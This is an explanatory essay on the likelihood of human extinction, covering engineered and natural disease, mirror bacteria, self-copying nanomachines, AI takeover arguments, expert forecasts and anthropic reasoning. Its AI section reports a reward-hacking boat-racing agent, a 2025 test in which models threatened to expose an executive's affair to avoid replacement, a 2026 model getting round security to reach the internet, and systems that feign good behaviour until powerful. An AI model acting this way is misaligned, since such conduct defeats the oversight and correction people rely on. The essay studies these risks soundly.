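A disease can spread to places no attacker has visited. To cause extinction, it would have to kill almost everyone it infected, infect almost everyone, and reach groups that have little contact with the rest of the world. Known diseases rarely combine even the first two. Rabies kills nearly everyone who develops symptoms but hardly ever passes between people. Measles spreads extremely well, but most patients recover.

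Patients who die or become bedridden within days have little time to infect others. A long period without symptoms would remove that limit. Untreated HIV takes years to kill and is fatal to almost everyone it infects, but it spreads only through certain kinds of close contact. Bostrom asked what would have happened if AIDS had been as contagious as the common cold. No known law of biology rules out a disease that is this deadly, slow and contagious, so the absence of one so far is only partly reassuring.

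A standard model of epidemics shows why some people would probably escape even then. Let *R* be the number of people that each patient infects at the start. If everyone mixes freely and nobody changes their behaviour, the share *s* of people who never catch the disease satisfies

*s* = e^(−*R*(1 − *s*)).

When *R* is 3, about 6 per cent of people escape infection. When *R* is 10, only about one in 22,000 does, which is still about 360,000 people worldwide. They escape by luck alone, because so few people are left to infect that the outbreak ends before reaching them. Some infected people would also survive. A disease that infected everyone on Earth and killed 99.9 per cent of them would leave 8 million alive.

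People do not mix freely, and they isolate themselves when they are afraid. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, the governor of American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. Neighbouring Western Samoa let in a ship carrying infected passengers and lost about a fifth of its population.

Animals provide evidence both for and against the idea that a disease could wipe out humanity. In 1950 Australian scientists released myxomatosis, a viral disease, to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected, but enough survived to breed. Milder strains of the virus soon became common, and the rabbits gradually became more resistant. However, in 2019 Ben Scheele and colleagues attributed the presumed extinction of 90 amphibian species to a fungal disease. The fungus can live in other hosts and survive for a time in water, so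 it does not disappear when one species becomes rare. Many of the lost frogs lived in only a few valleys. Humans are much better placed because they live across the world and can organise quarantines, but the frogs show that disease can wipe out a species.

Evolution does not favour a germ that kills all its hosts, but an attacker might design one deliberately. Researchers could also create a deadly germ by accident. Bostrom described how Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus for mice produced one that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. The virus does not affect people.

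An attacker would still have to reach isolated groups. Nobody could test in advance whether a disease would spread to everyone, and governments would start closing borders once people fell ill. An attacker might release more than one disease or strike again later, but each addition would make the plot harder to carry out and easier to discover. Killing a large share of humanity is the more realistic fear because far fewer things would have to go right.

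### Mirror bacteria

Mirror bacteria could weaken the protection of isolation, which is one reason the scientists who warned about them in December 2024 were alarmed. Many molecules in living things could exist in either a left-handed or a right-handed form, and a mirror bacterium would use the forms opposite to those in natural life.

Besides escaping immune defences, a mirror bacterium might be safe from the viruses and microscopic animals that normally keep bacteria in check. If it could find enough food outside the laboratory, it might spread through soil and water and infect plants, animals and people. Wind or migrating birds could then carry it even to an island that turned away every ship.

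Each of those steps is plausible, but nobody has tested them all together. Many nutrients have a handedness too, so a mirror bacterium might starve or grow too slowly to cause much disease. Some drugs would probably still work against it because they have no handedness. The scientists who issued the warning thought building such an organism was probably at least a decade away. They argued against waiting for better evidence because the decisive experiment would be to create the organism.

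The warning led to meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, where scientists discussed which research to forbid. The choice is difficult because mirror proteins can serve as long-lasting medicines, but building a complete mirror version of the machinery that cells use to make proteins would bring scientists much closer to creating a mirror organism.

### Does AI help people make pathogens?

Joy feared that knowledge alone would one day let small groups build weapons of mass destruction. Chatbots can now explain a lot of biology, but laboratory work also depends on practical skill. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how much chatbots help novices.

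Researchers randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups, one that could use AI chatbots and one that had only the ordinary internet. Both groups attempted tasks that resemble the work of producing a virus. About 5 per cent of the chatbot group completed the core tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet group, and chance could easily explain the difference. The chatbot group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. In a later analysis, the researchers estimated that chatbots raised success on a typical task by a factor of about 1.4, but the plausible range ran from a one-quarter reduction to more than a doubling.

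These results count against the claim that mid-2025 chatbots could turn an untrained person into a competent virologist. They are much weaker evidence about newer systems or about trained biologists, who already have the practical skill and might use AI to design something new. Causing extinction would also be far harder than producing a known virus.

### Self-copying machines

A swarm of self-copying robots, which Bostrom feared, would keep doubling, so it could grow from a speck to a global disaster without a long middle stage. Starting from one robot with the mass of a bacterium, the swarm would need about a hundred doublings to match the mass of all life on Earth. After ninety, it would have consumed only about a thousandth of that mass.

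Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, worked out some physical limits in a 2000 paper on "global ecophagy." The robots would release heat as they broke chemical bonds and built new ones, so the faster they worked, the hotter they would make their surroundings. Freitas calculated that a swarm slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would need around 20 months to finish. A faster swarm would be easier to notice, so he recommended using satellites to monitor continuously for unexplained hot spots.

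By his calculation, a sudden, invisible end is much less likely. The robots would still be dangerous, because 20 months is very little time to invent a defence from nothing. Bostrom's advice to prepare defences first would therefore still apply.

Drexler, who had made the idea of runaway replicators famous, later played it down. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that nanotechnology would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves. Tiny tools could be fixed inside a factory and supplied with materials and instructions from outside, so they could not survive on their own if they got out. Someone would therefore have to design "grey goo", a runaway swarm of replicators, on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler thought other deliberate uses of nanotechnology, such as new weapons, deserved more concern.

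Bostrom had also thought an accident less likely than malice. He suggested that engineers could make the machines depend on a chemical that does not occur in nature, or design them so that almost any copying error would stop them from working. But he warned that military pressure might override such precautions, as it had when governments put nuclear missiles on high alert.

Chemists have built molecules that move or assemble other molecules, and physicists can move single atoms with special microscopes. But no one has publicly shown a non-living machine that can survive outdoors and copy itself from materials it finds there. Living cells already do this, so an engineered organism is a more immediate concern than a self-copying machine.

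### How AI might kill everyone

Artificial intelligence is not in itself a way of killing people. The fear is that a system more capable than its makers would find one. The usual argument has five steps:

1. Developers build a system that plans, invents and persuades far better than people can.
2. It pursues goals that they did not intend.
3. It resists correction, because people who switch it off or change it would stop it from reaching those goals.
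4. It gains so much control over computers, money and machinery that people cannot stop it.
5. Its later actions kill everyone, either because people are in its way or because it uses up things they need.

A superintelligence could kill everyone without hating anyone. In Bostrom's example, someone asks a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing everyone, including the person who asked.

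The second step has some support from experience. Developers train a system by rewarding certain behaviour, which is not always the behaviour they want. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets. The program learned to drive in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly without finishing the race. Modern systems understand instructions far better, so they are unlikely to make such a crude mistake. But a system may understand what people want and still not pursue it, just as a fraudster may understand a client's wishes and act against them.

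The third step is mainly a logical argument that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and without interruption, so systems with very different goals might all resist being switched off. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a test in which models from several companies could read and send e-mail in a fictional office. Many threatened to reveal an executive's affair to avoid being replaced. The researchers had designed the story to leave few other options, so the test shows that such behaviour is possible, but not how often it would occur in ordinary use.

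The September 2026 incident at OpenAI, in which a model got round security measures to reach the internet, bears on the third and fourth steps. It shows that a capable system can exceed its authority in the real world and that a leading company can fail to contain it. It is not evidence that the model meant to harm anyone or to seize lasting control. OpenAI was able to pause most of its capable models afterwards, whereas the argument for extinction requires a system that nobody can pause.

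However, people learn only about the escapes they detect. A system skilled enough to hide its actions would leave fewer incidents to study, so a record of clumsy failures cannot show that more capable systems will be as easy to catch.

### From losing control to losing everyone

A system could take control and still leave people alive. It might need workers, have some other reason to preserve humans, or not bother to kill those who posed no threat. Such a takeover would be a disaster, and possibly an existential one by Bostrom's definition, but the fifth step, from control to extinction, needs its own argument.

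Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined that step for the research organisation RAND in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then looked for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or the climate.

They thought nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, even if AI caused it, because people are too numerous and too widely spread. They could not rule out engineered disease, but an AI would have to infect nearly everyone and then deal with the isolated groups that remained. They could not rule out deliberate climate change either. Releasing enough of certain very powerful greenhouse gases might make the whole planet, including islands, too hot to live on, but producing the gases would take large factories and a lot of time, and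 people might notice.

The RAND researchers concluded that in all three cases an AI would have to aim to kill everyone, control the physical systems involved, win human help while hiding its purpose, and keep itself running without people. Today's AI systems depend on workers who repair power lines, cool data centres and make chips, so a system that killed everyone now would soon stop working too. Advanced robots could remove this protection by doing those jobs.

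The study is useful because it identifies specific obstacles to human extinction instead of relying on a vague fear, and it suggests that people would often have time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares object to this reasoning. They argue that people can expect a superintelligence to be able to kill them without knowing how it would do so, just as a beginner can be confident of losing to the best chess computer without knowing which moves will win the game.

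The chess comparison is convincing once a hostile superintelligence is competing with people. It is less convincing when applied to the physical world, because a chess computer starts with as many pieces as its opponent, whereas an AI starts on machines that people own and can switch off. A superintelligence could not escape the limits on heat, energy and materials that Freitas applied to nanotechnology. But it might find an unexpected way to kill everyone within those limits, and the RAND researchers could examine only methods that people had thought of.

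*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slower possibility in which no AI sets out to kill anyone. Companies and governments replace workers, managers and soldiers with AI because it is cheaper and better. As institutions come to depend less on human labour, taxes and support, they have less reason to serve human needs. People might eventually lose access to land, energy or food without any single moment when they could have resisted. But for this to happen, people would have to keep surrendering influence for decades while their lives got worse. Voters and owners would have a long time to change course before they became powerless.

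Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, doubt that people would lose control of AI in the first place. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform factories because owners had to reorganise work around it. They expect AI to spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous, because organisations there demand evidence before they trust a new tool.

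They also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant system can do little damage if nobody gives it access to money, weapons or machinery, and its owners can limit that access as they do for human employees. They think a system foolish enough to destroy the world over a badly worded instruction would fail at many smaller tasks first, so nobody would put it in charge of anything important. They recommend monitoring systems, limiting their permissions and preparing to recover from failures.

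This argument is a strong reply to the scenario in which a machine takes over the world the day after a laboratory switches it on. It is weaker against a system that pretends to behave well until it has enough power to stop pretending. It also depends on organisations being patient. The incident at OpenAI happened at a company with unusually strong reasons to control its models, and many organisations that adopt AI will have less expertise. Rival companies or armies may also give a system more authority than they would like because they fear falling behind.

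Nuclear forces are one area where governments still appear to be cautious about using AI. Kristensen and Korda write that AI is assumed to help mainly with maintenance, training and routine monitoring, not with launch decisions or choosing targets. But governments keep these systems highly secret, so outsiders cannot easily check this.

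## How likely extinction is, and how far the estimates can be trusted

Any estimate of the probability of human extinction is partly a personal judgement, because nobody can check it the way an insurer can check the yearly chance of a house fire against millions of houses. The estimates also often refer to different events and different periods, so they are less comparable than they look.

### Estimates by individual writers

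Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be "misguided" to put the probability of existential disaster below 25 per cent, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He set no end date. His figure covers every outcome he defines as an existential disaster, including one in which humanity survives but never becomes posthuman, so it is not an estimate of the chance that everyone dies. The Transhumanist FAQ gives a minimum of 20 per cent.

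In *The End of the World*, Leslie put the chance of extinction at about 30 per cent over the next five centuries, or roughly 7 per cent per century if the danger is spread evenly. Rees wrote in *Our Final Century* that present civilisation had no better than an even chance of surviving to 2100. His estimate also covers collapses from which humanity would recover, so a person could accept it and still think extinction very unlikely.

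In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe within a hundred years at about one in six. He gave artificial intelligence one in 10, engineered pandemics one in 30, and nuclear war and climate change one in 1,000 each. He gave unforeseen human-made dangers one in 30 and the remaining ones he could name one in 50. He put all natural hazards other than disease at one in 10,000 combined. He warned that any of these figures could be three times too high or too low. His total assumes that people will respond to the dangers, and he thought the risk would be about one in three if they did not.

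More than half of Ord's total comes from AI, and his other figures combine to about 9 per cent. In a 2024 talk, "The Precipice Revisited", he judged that the risk from climate change had fallen and the risk from nuclear war had risen, but he did not publish a new table.

### A tournament between experts and forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to test whether argument would bring such estimates closer together. According to a later post by Bridget Williams, 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, mostly in geopolitics. The other 80 were experts on AI, disease, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Superforecasters have proven themselves only over short periods. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their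 advantage in geopolitical forecasting lasts for several years, but this doesn't show that they can forecast as far ahead as 2100.

Participants first made forecasts alone, then in teams from their own group, then in mixed teams, and finally read other teams' arguments. They could earn money for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

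According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent. The table lists their figures for particular causes beside Ord's, which cover all existential catastrophes and a slightly longer period.

| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe | Experts: extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
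|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 10% | 3% | 0.38% |
| Engineered disease | about 3% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 0.55% | 0.074% |
| All causes | about 17% | 6% | 1% |

The superforecasters were less worried than Ord overall, and they also ranked the dangers differently. They thought nuclear war was about seven times as likely as engineered disease to cause extinction, whereas Ord thought engineered disease was about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters' figures for disease deserve less weight than their others, because the organisers worried about spreading dangerous ideas and asked that question in a separate survey, where participants did not debate it as they did in the main tournament.

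### Why the debate changed few minds

After four months of argument, the two groups disagreed about as much as before. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) call this puzzling if the participants were weighing the evidence methodically, because each side had heard the other's best arguments. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when no result will soon prove them wrong. Consistent with this, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

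Some participants blamed the format. In comments beneath the institute's announcement, one said that replies took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the original reasoning. Others mentioned hastily written notes or teams of a dozen mostly anonymous people. Better conversation might have narrowed the gap.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people from the two extremes of the AI debate. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics put it at 0.12 per cent. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent evaluators would discover that an AI could copy itself, obtain resources and avoid being switched off. They expected the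 answer to close only about a twentieth of the gap between their estimates.

The sceptics and the worried group disagreed much less about the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a great fall in population or widespread misery in that time. The sceptics also thought AI could do great harm, but they mostly expected the danger to arrive more slowly, which would give people longer to deal with it.

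Self-selection probably explains some of the difference between the experts' and superforecasters' estimates in the original tournament. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes extinction unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Specialists who didn't take the subject seriously had little reason to sign up or to stay for all four months.

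### What the first results showed

By 2025 the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that superforecasters and experts in the relevant fields were almost equally accurate. Neither group beat a simple rule that assumed existing trends would continue.

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters more than the experts. In July 2025 AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance, and the experts 8.6 per cent. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and the experts 24.6 per cent.

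This somewhat weakens the superforecasters' reassuring view of AI, because people who expect slow progress also expect more time to make the technology safe. But forecasters who misjudged when AI would win a mathematics medal could still be right that humans will keep control. The institute found no significant link between the accuracy of participants' earlier forecasts and how likely they thought extinction was.

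Humanity's survival to 2101 would be only weak evidence about which forecasts of extinction were better. A forecast that gave extinction a 1 per cent chance implies a 99 per cent chance of survival, compared with 94 per cent for a forecast of 6 per cent, so survival would favour the lower forecast by a factor of only 99/94, or about 1.05. If humanity died out, nobody would be left to compare the forecasts. Only intermediate events, such as how well companies control the systems they build, can usefully test them.

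### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research project, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean about 18 per cent. A year earlier the median had been 5 per cent.

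The median does not show how widely the respondents' answers varied. Hanania points out in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of them answered 1 per cent or less and another quarter 25 per cent or more. He concludes that the field cannot agree on anything, which is a fair reading of a spread that wide.

People often misquote the result too. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, describes it in TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) as roughly a 10 per cent chance that the technology "kills us all". But the question combined extinction with people living on under the control of machines, so nobody can work out the chance of extinction alone from the answers. The main version of the question also set no deadline.

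AI Impacts invited nearly 20,000 researchers who had published in leading journals and conferences, and about 10 per cent replied. A reader of Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), which presents the previous round, suspected that researchers who were not worried had been less likely to open the survey. But the survey's organisers think that staff at the leading AI companies, some of whom are very worried, are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear, but it could be more than trivial. When the audience at a Harvard debate answered almost the same question, the median answer was between 40 and 60 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

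Small changes in wording also affect the estimates. In the December 2024 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about the automation of every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2098, 56 years later, although the two events are hard to tell apart.

The Forecasting Research Institute found a still larger effect in a survey of the public. People who stated the chance of extinction as odds ("one in X") gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. The two groups had also seen different examples, so the format may not be the only cause. An employee of the institute expected experts to be much less susceptible, because most of them had settled views beforehand. That is plausible, but even an effect a hundredth as large would turn 10 per cent into about one in 100,000.

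Other recent polls have the same problems on a smaller scale. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about AI causing extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors answered between 60 and 80 per cent, while others thought the evidence was very weak or declined to guess. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* describes a study in which more than 270 experts estimated a 10 per cent chance of an AI catastrophe within five years unless governments and companies add safeguards. But the study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and Covid-19 exceeded both without coming close to causing extinction.

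AI researchers' personal estimates vary widely. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10 per cent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton called 10 per cent over the same period "not an unreasonable estimate", but added that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The figures collected in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) range from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's 99.9 per cent to less than 0.01 per cent from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI.

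Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove. A bare "10 per cent" hardly meets that standard. Company researchers know things that outsiders don't, particularly about how their systems misbehave, so their accounts are worth hearing, but that knowledge doesn't give them a method for calculating the probability that everyone dies.

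### The natural background rate

One part of the total rests on much better evidence. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used the age of the human species to limit the risk from natural causes. *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If nature had a constant chance *μ* of wiping out the species in any year, the chance of surviving that long would be

(1 − *μ*)^200,000.

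If *μ* were one in 14,000, our species would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving as long as it has, so the true rate is almost certainly lower. At one in 87,000, or about 0.1 per cent per century, the chance would have been about one in ten, so the true rate is probably lower still. Based on the much longer survival of the genus *Homo*, the researchers thought the yearly rate was probably below one in 870,000, or about 0.01 per cent per century.

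The method's great advantage is that nobody has to list the hazards. An unknown natural danger would have threatened early humans too, so their survival is evidence against it. For the same reason, the method cannot measure the risk from dangers they never faced, such as hydrogen bombs and engineered viruses.

People haven't lived with those inventions long enough for the same arithmetic to help either. The first atomic bomb was built 81 years ago. If the risk of extinction had been 2.8 per cent a year, humanity would still have had a one-in-ten chance of surviving those years, yet at that rate it would have about a 94 per cent chance of dying out within a century. Hardly anyone believes the danger is that great, but the record since 1945 is too short to rule it out.

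### What survivors can infer

Any argument from humanity's past survival has to account for Bostrom's warning that only survivors can look back on such a record. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect, meaning that the conditions that allow someone to observe something also bias what they observe.

Suppose intelligent species arise on 1,000 planets. If the planets are safe, 990 of the species may still be alive after some long period, but if the planets are dangerous, perhaps only 10 will be. In both cases, every surviving species looks back on an unbroken record of survival.

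The warning has less force for a record as long as 200,000 years. If natural hazards usually destroyed intelligent species quickly, most observers would belong to young species with short histories. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested several models of the bias and concluded that it was unlikely to change their limits much. Craters on the Moon can also help correct for the bias. A huge asteroid strike on Earth in the recent past would have prevented humans from evolving, so Earth's craters could understate the danger. The Moon has suffered a similar bombardment, but a huge strike there would not have prevented humans from evolving.

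Selection effects also matter most for disasters that leave no survivors. A nuclear war that killed half of humanity would leave billions of people alive to observe it, so the absence of such a war since 1945 is ordinary evidence of how likely one is, though it covers only 81 years.

### The Great Filter

Astronomers have found no sign of another civilisation, although the Milky Way contains at least 100 billion stars, many much older than the Sun. This absence may also be evidence about the future. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the 1990s that at least one step between a lifeless planet and a civilisation that spreads visibly through space must be extremely improbable. He called this obstacle the Great Filter.

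If the filter was the origin of life or of complex cells, humans are already past it. If it comes later, almost every civilisation that reaches roughly the human level fails soon afterwards, perhaps by destroying itself. Bostrom concluded that finding independent life on another planet would be bad news, because it would show that the early steps are easy. Finding animals would be worse than finding microbes. In 2002 he thought that several past steps could plausibly have been the filter, and that the argument gave only subtle hints about humanity's prospects.

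A future filter could be something other than extinction. Civilisations might stop advancing, stay at home or spread in ways that astronomers cannot detect. Hostile AI is a particularly weak candidate for the filter, because a machine that killed its makers for their resources would probably go on to look for more, and its expansion would then be visible.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" (2018), by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord, questions whether the lack of any sign of alien civilisations needs a special explanation. Scientists often estimate the number of civilisations by multiplying together a best guess for each step needed for one to arise. The paper's example has nine steps and 100 billion stars. If the chance of passing each step is exactly one in ten, there should be about 100 civilisations, and an empty galaxy is practically impossible. If each chance is instead unknown,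 and equally likely to be anything from zero to one in five, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the galaxy has about a 21 per cent chance of being empty. This is because a few very low values are enough to bring the product close to zero.

"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" uses ranges that reflect actual scientific uncertainty and puts the chance that humans are alone in the galaxy at 53 to 99.6 per cent. If so, it is unsurprising that we have found no sign of other civilisations, and their absence gives us little reason to infer that a disaster lies ahead. The result depends heavily on scientists' great uncertainty about how life began.

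A 2025 paper in *Science Advances* by Daniel Mills and colleagues, however, challenges the "hard steps" model that the physicist Brandon Carter proposed in 1983. Carter noticed that humans appeared late, some 4.5 billion years into Earth's history and perhaps only a billion years before the brightening Sun makes the planet uninhabitable. He inferred that evolution had to get through several steps so improbable that most planets never complete them, which would put a strong filter in the past.

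Mills and colleagues suggest that the timing of major evolutionary steps depended on environmental conditions. Animals could not have appeared before there was enough oxygen, but once conditions were right they may have evolved at an ordinary pace. A step that seems to have happened only once may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to competitors. If so, the history of life gives less reason to think that humanity has passed the filter. But planets that stay habitable long enough could be rare, so the argument does not establish that a filter lies ahead.

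### The doomsday argument

Carter also thought of the doomsday argument, which Leslie developed at length. It starts from a person's place in the order of human births and needs no facts about weapons or diseases.

About 100 billion people have been born so far. Suppose there are only two possibilities. Either humanity ends early, after 200 billion people, or it ends late, after 200 trillion. Suppose also that the ordinary evidence gives an early end a probability of 5 per cent. If someone alive today is equally likely to be any of the people who ever live, the chance of being roughly the 100-billionth is 1,000 times greater in the small population than in the large one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the early end a probability of

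(0.05 × 1,000) / (0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 1) ≈ 98 per cent.

At the present rate of about 130 million births a year, the second 100 billion people would be born in less than 800 years. A mild worry has therefore become near certainty without anyone having examined a specific danger.

The main objection is that the calculation ignores the fact that a particular person exists, which might seem likelier if there are more people. The large population has 1,000 times as many people, so on this view the starting odds should favour it by an extra factor of 1,000. That exactly cancels the doomsday factor and returns the probability to 5 per cent.

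This objection to the doomsday argument has a strange consequence. If physicists had two equally good theories, and one implied a trillion times as many observers as the other, a philosopher who accepted the objection's reasoning could declare the theory with more observers almost certainly true without an experiment. Bostrom, who invented that example, prefers a different response to the doomsday argument. He wrote in 2002 that the argument may be sound in theory but that humanity's actual situation does not meet some of its conditions.

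One problem with the doomsday argument is that it treats a person as a random sample from a group, and there is no agreed way to choose the group. If the group includes only biological humans, it could end because everyone becomes posthuman, which transhumanists would celebrate. If it includes posthumans, the argument implies that there will be few of them. The argument is therefore a poor reason to change any estimate of extinction. This also weakens Leslie's 30 per cent, since he took the argument into account.

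### Are the published estimates inflated?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in his essay series "Exaggerating the Risks" that prominent estimates are much higher than their evidence supports. He finds little in the scientific literature to support even Ord's estimate of a one in 1,000 chance of extinction from climate change. He also thinks writers have moved too quickly from the fact that biotechnology is improving to the conclusion that engineered disease has a several per cent chance of ending humanity.

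His discussion of AI concerns one of the few estimates whose author showed the working. In a 2021 report the philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke the danger into six claims and gave each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

- It becomes possible by 2070 to build AI systems that plan and act with advanced abilities (65 per cent).
- People have strong incentives to build them (80 per cent).
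- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones (40 per cent).
- Some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage (65 per cent).
- This grows until humanity has permanently lost power (40 per cent).
- That loss is an existential catastrophe (95 per cent).

The product is about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall figure to more than 10 per cent.

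Thorstad objects mainly to the step to seeking power. Power may help with many goals, but it takes a further argument to show that real systems would pursue it as far as disempowering everyone, and he finds that argument weak. The total is also sensitive to its inputs, and would fall from 5 per cent to about 1.3 per cent if each of the six probabilities were a fifth lower. But the first two claims look considerably more likely to be true now than they did in 2021, which pushes the total up.

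The strongest reply is that the lack of an argument for a high figure does not justify a low one. Someone who answers 0.01 per cent is also judging unprecedented events, and claims far more confidence than someone who answers 5 per cent. The superforecasters' record on AI shows that sceptics can misjudge how quickly a danger develops.

Researchers on engineered disease also reply that they cannot publish their best evidence without helping a would-be murderer. The tournament's organisers changed their questions because of this concern. But secrecy can protect weak arguments from criticism, and outsiders can't tell whether they are being asked to trust one. Governments could reduce the problem by letting independent scientists with security clearance review the evidence and publish their conclusions.

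Bostrom argued in 2002 that even if the probability of extinction were only about 1 per cent, the subject would still deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. This is persuasive, since most people would find a 1 per cent chance of dying along with everyone they know intolerable. The argument is less obviously persuasive at one in 100,000, and some of the figures Thorstad criticises could be that far off.

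## Whether enhanced people would make extinction less likely

Most of the danger in the published estimates comes from things people might build or do, so changing people might reduce it. Walker bet that posthumans would be both more virtuous and more intelligent than the humans who now control dangerous technologies. But people could become more intelligent without becoming more virtuous, and philosophers have argued since 2008 about what would happen if they did.

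### Easier to harm than to help

The argument began with a paper by Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who later expanded it into a book, *Unfit for the Future* (2012). In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) explain that humans evolved in small groups with simple tools and still care mostly about the people near them and the near future, but their technology now affects the whole planet. In the mid-20th century a few states gained the power to destroy the world, and in this century "perhaps millions" of people will gain it. Persson and Savulescu use the term "Ultimate Harm" for an act that makes worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

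They think this power is dangerous partly because harming is easier than helping. Most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd, but few ever get the chance to save as many. Protecting a life also means maintaining all the countless conditions it depends on, when removing just one can end it. And no good deed could be as great as Ultimate Harm, because no single act could guarantee that worthwhile life continues for ever.

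The bioethicist John Harris rejected the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. In *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2010), he pointed to the passenger who overpowered a bomber on a flight to Detroit in 2009 and probably saved all 290 people on board. He added that vaccines have saved lives on the same scale as diseases once took them. Persson and Savulescu replied that a rescuer can act only when there is a threat to avert, and that such chances are rare. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas attackers could release the virus in the world's major airports far more quickly.

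Harris is right that defenders can save enormous numbers of people, but to prevent extinction they have to succeed every time.

Persson and Savulescu conclude that cognitive enhancement is dangerous in one respect, because it would speed up science and so put weapons of mass destruction within reach of more people. They therefore want research into moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or other biological methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They think education alone is too slow, because people have improved so little morally since the time of Confucius and Socrates.

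### How the danger grows with numbers

Suppose that *N* people are able to cause a catastrophe and that each has a chance *p* of doing so in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that at least one of them does it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

The table uses an invented value of one in a million for *p*.

| People able to cause a catastrophe | Chance of one in a year |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% |
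| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | over 99.99% |

Independence means that knowing what one person does would not help us predict what the others will do, which is unlikely to be true. For example, all the attackers might rely on the same weapon, and it might not work. Suppose there is an even chance that it is useless, and that otherwise each person has a two in a million chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The average is still one in a million, but with a million people the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 63 to 43 per cent. A failed attack might also lead governments to tighten their defences before the next one.

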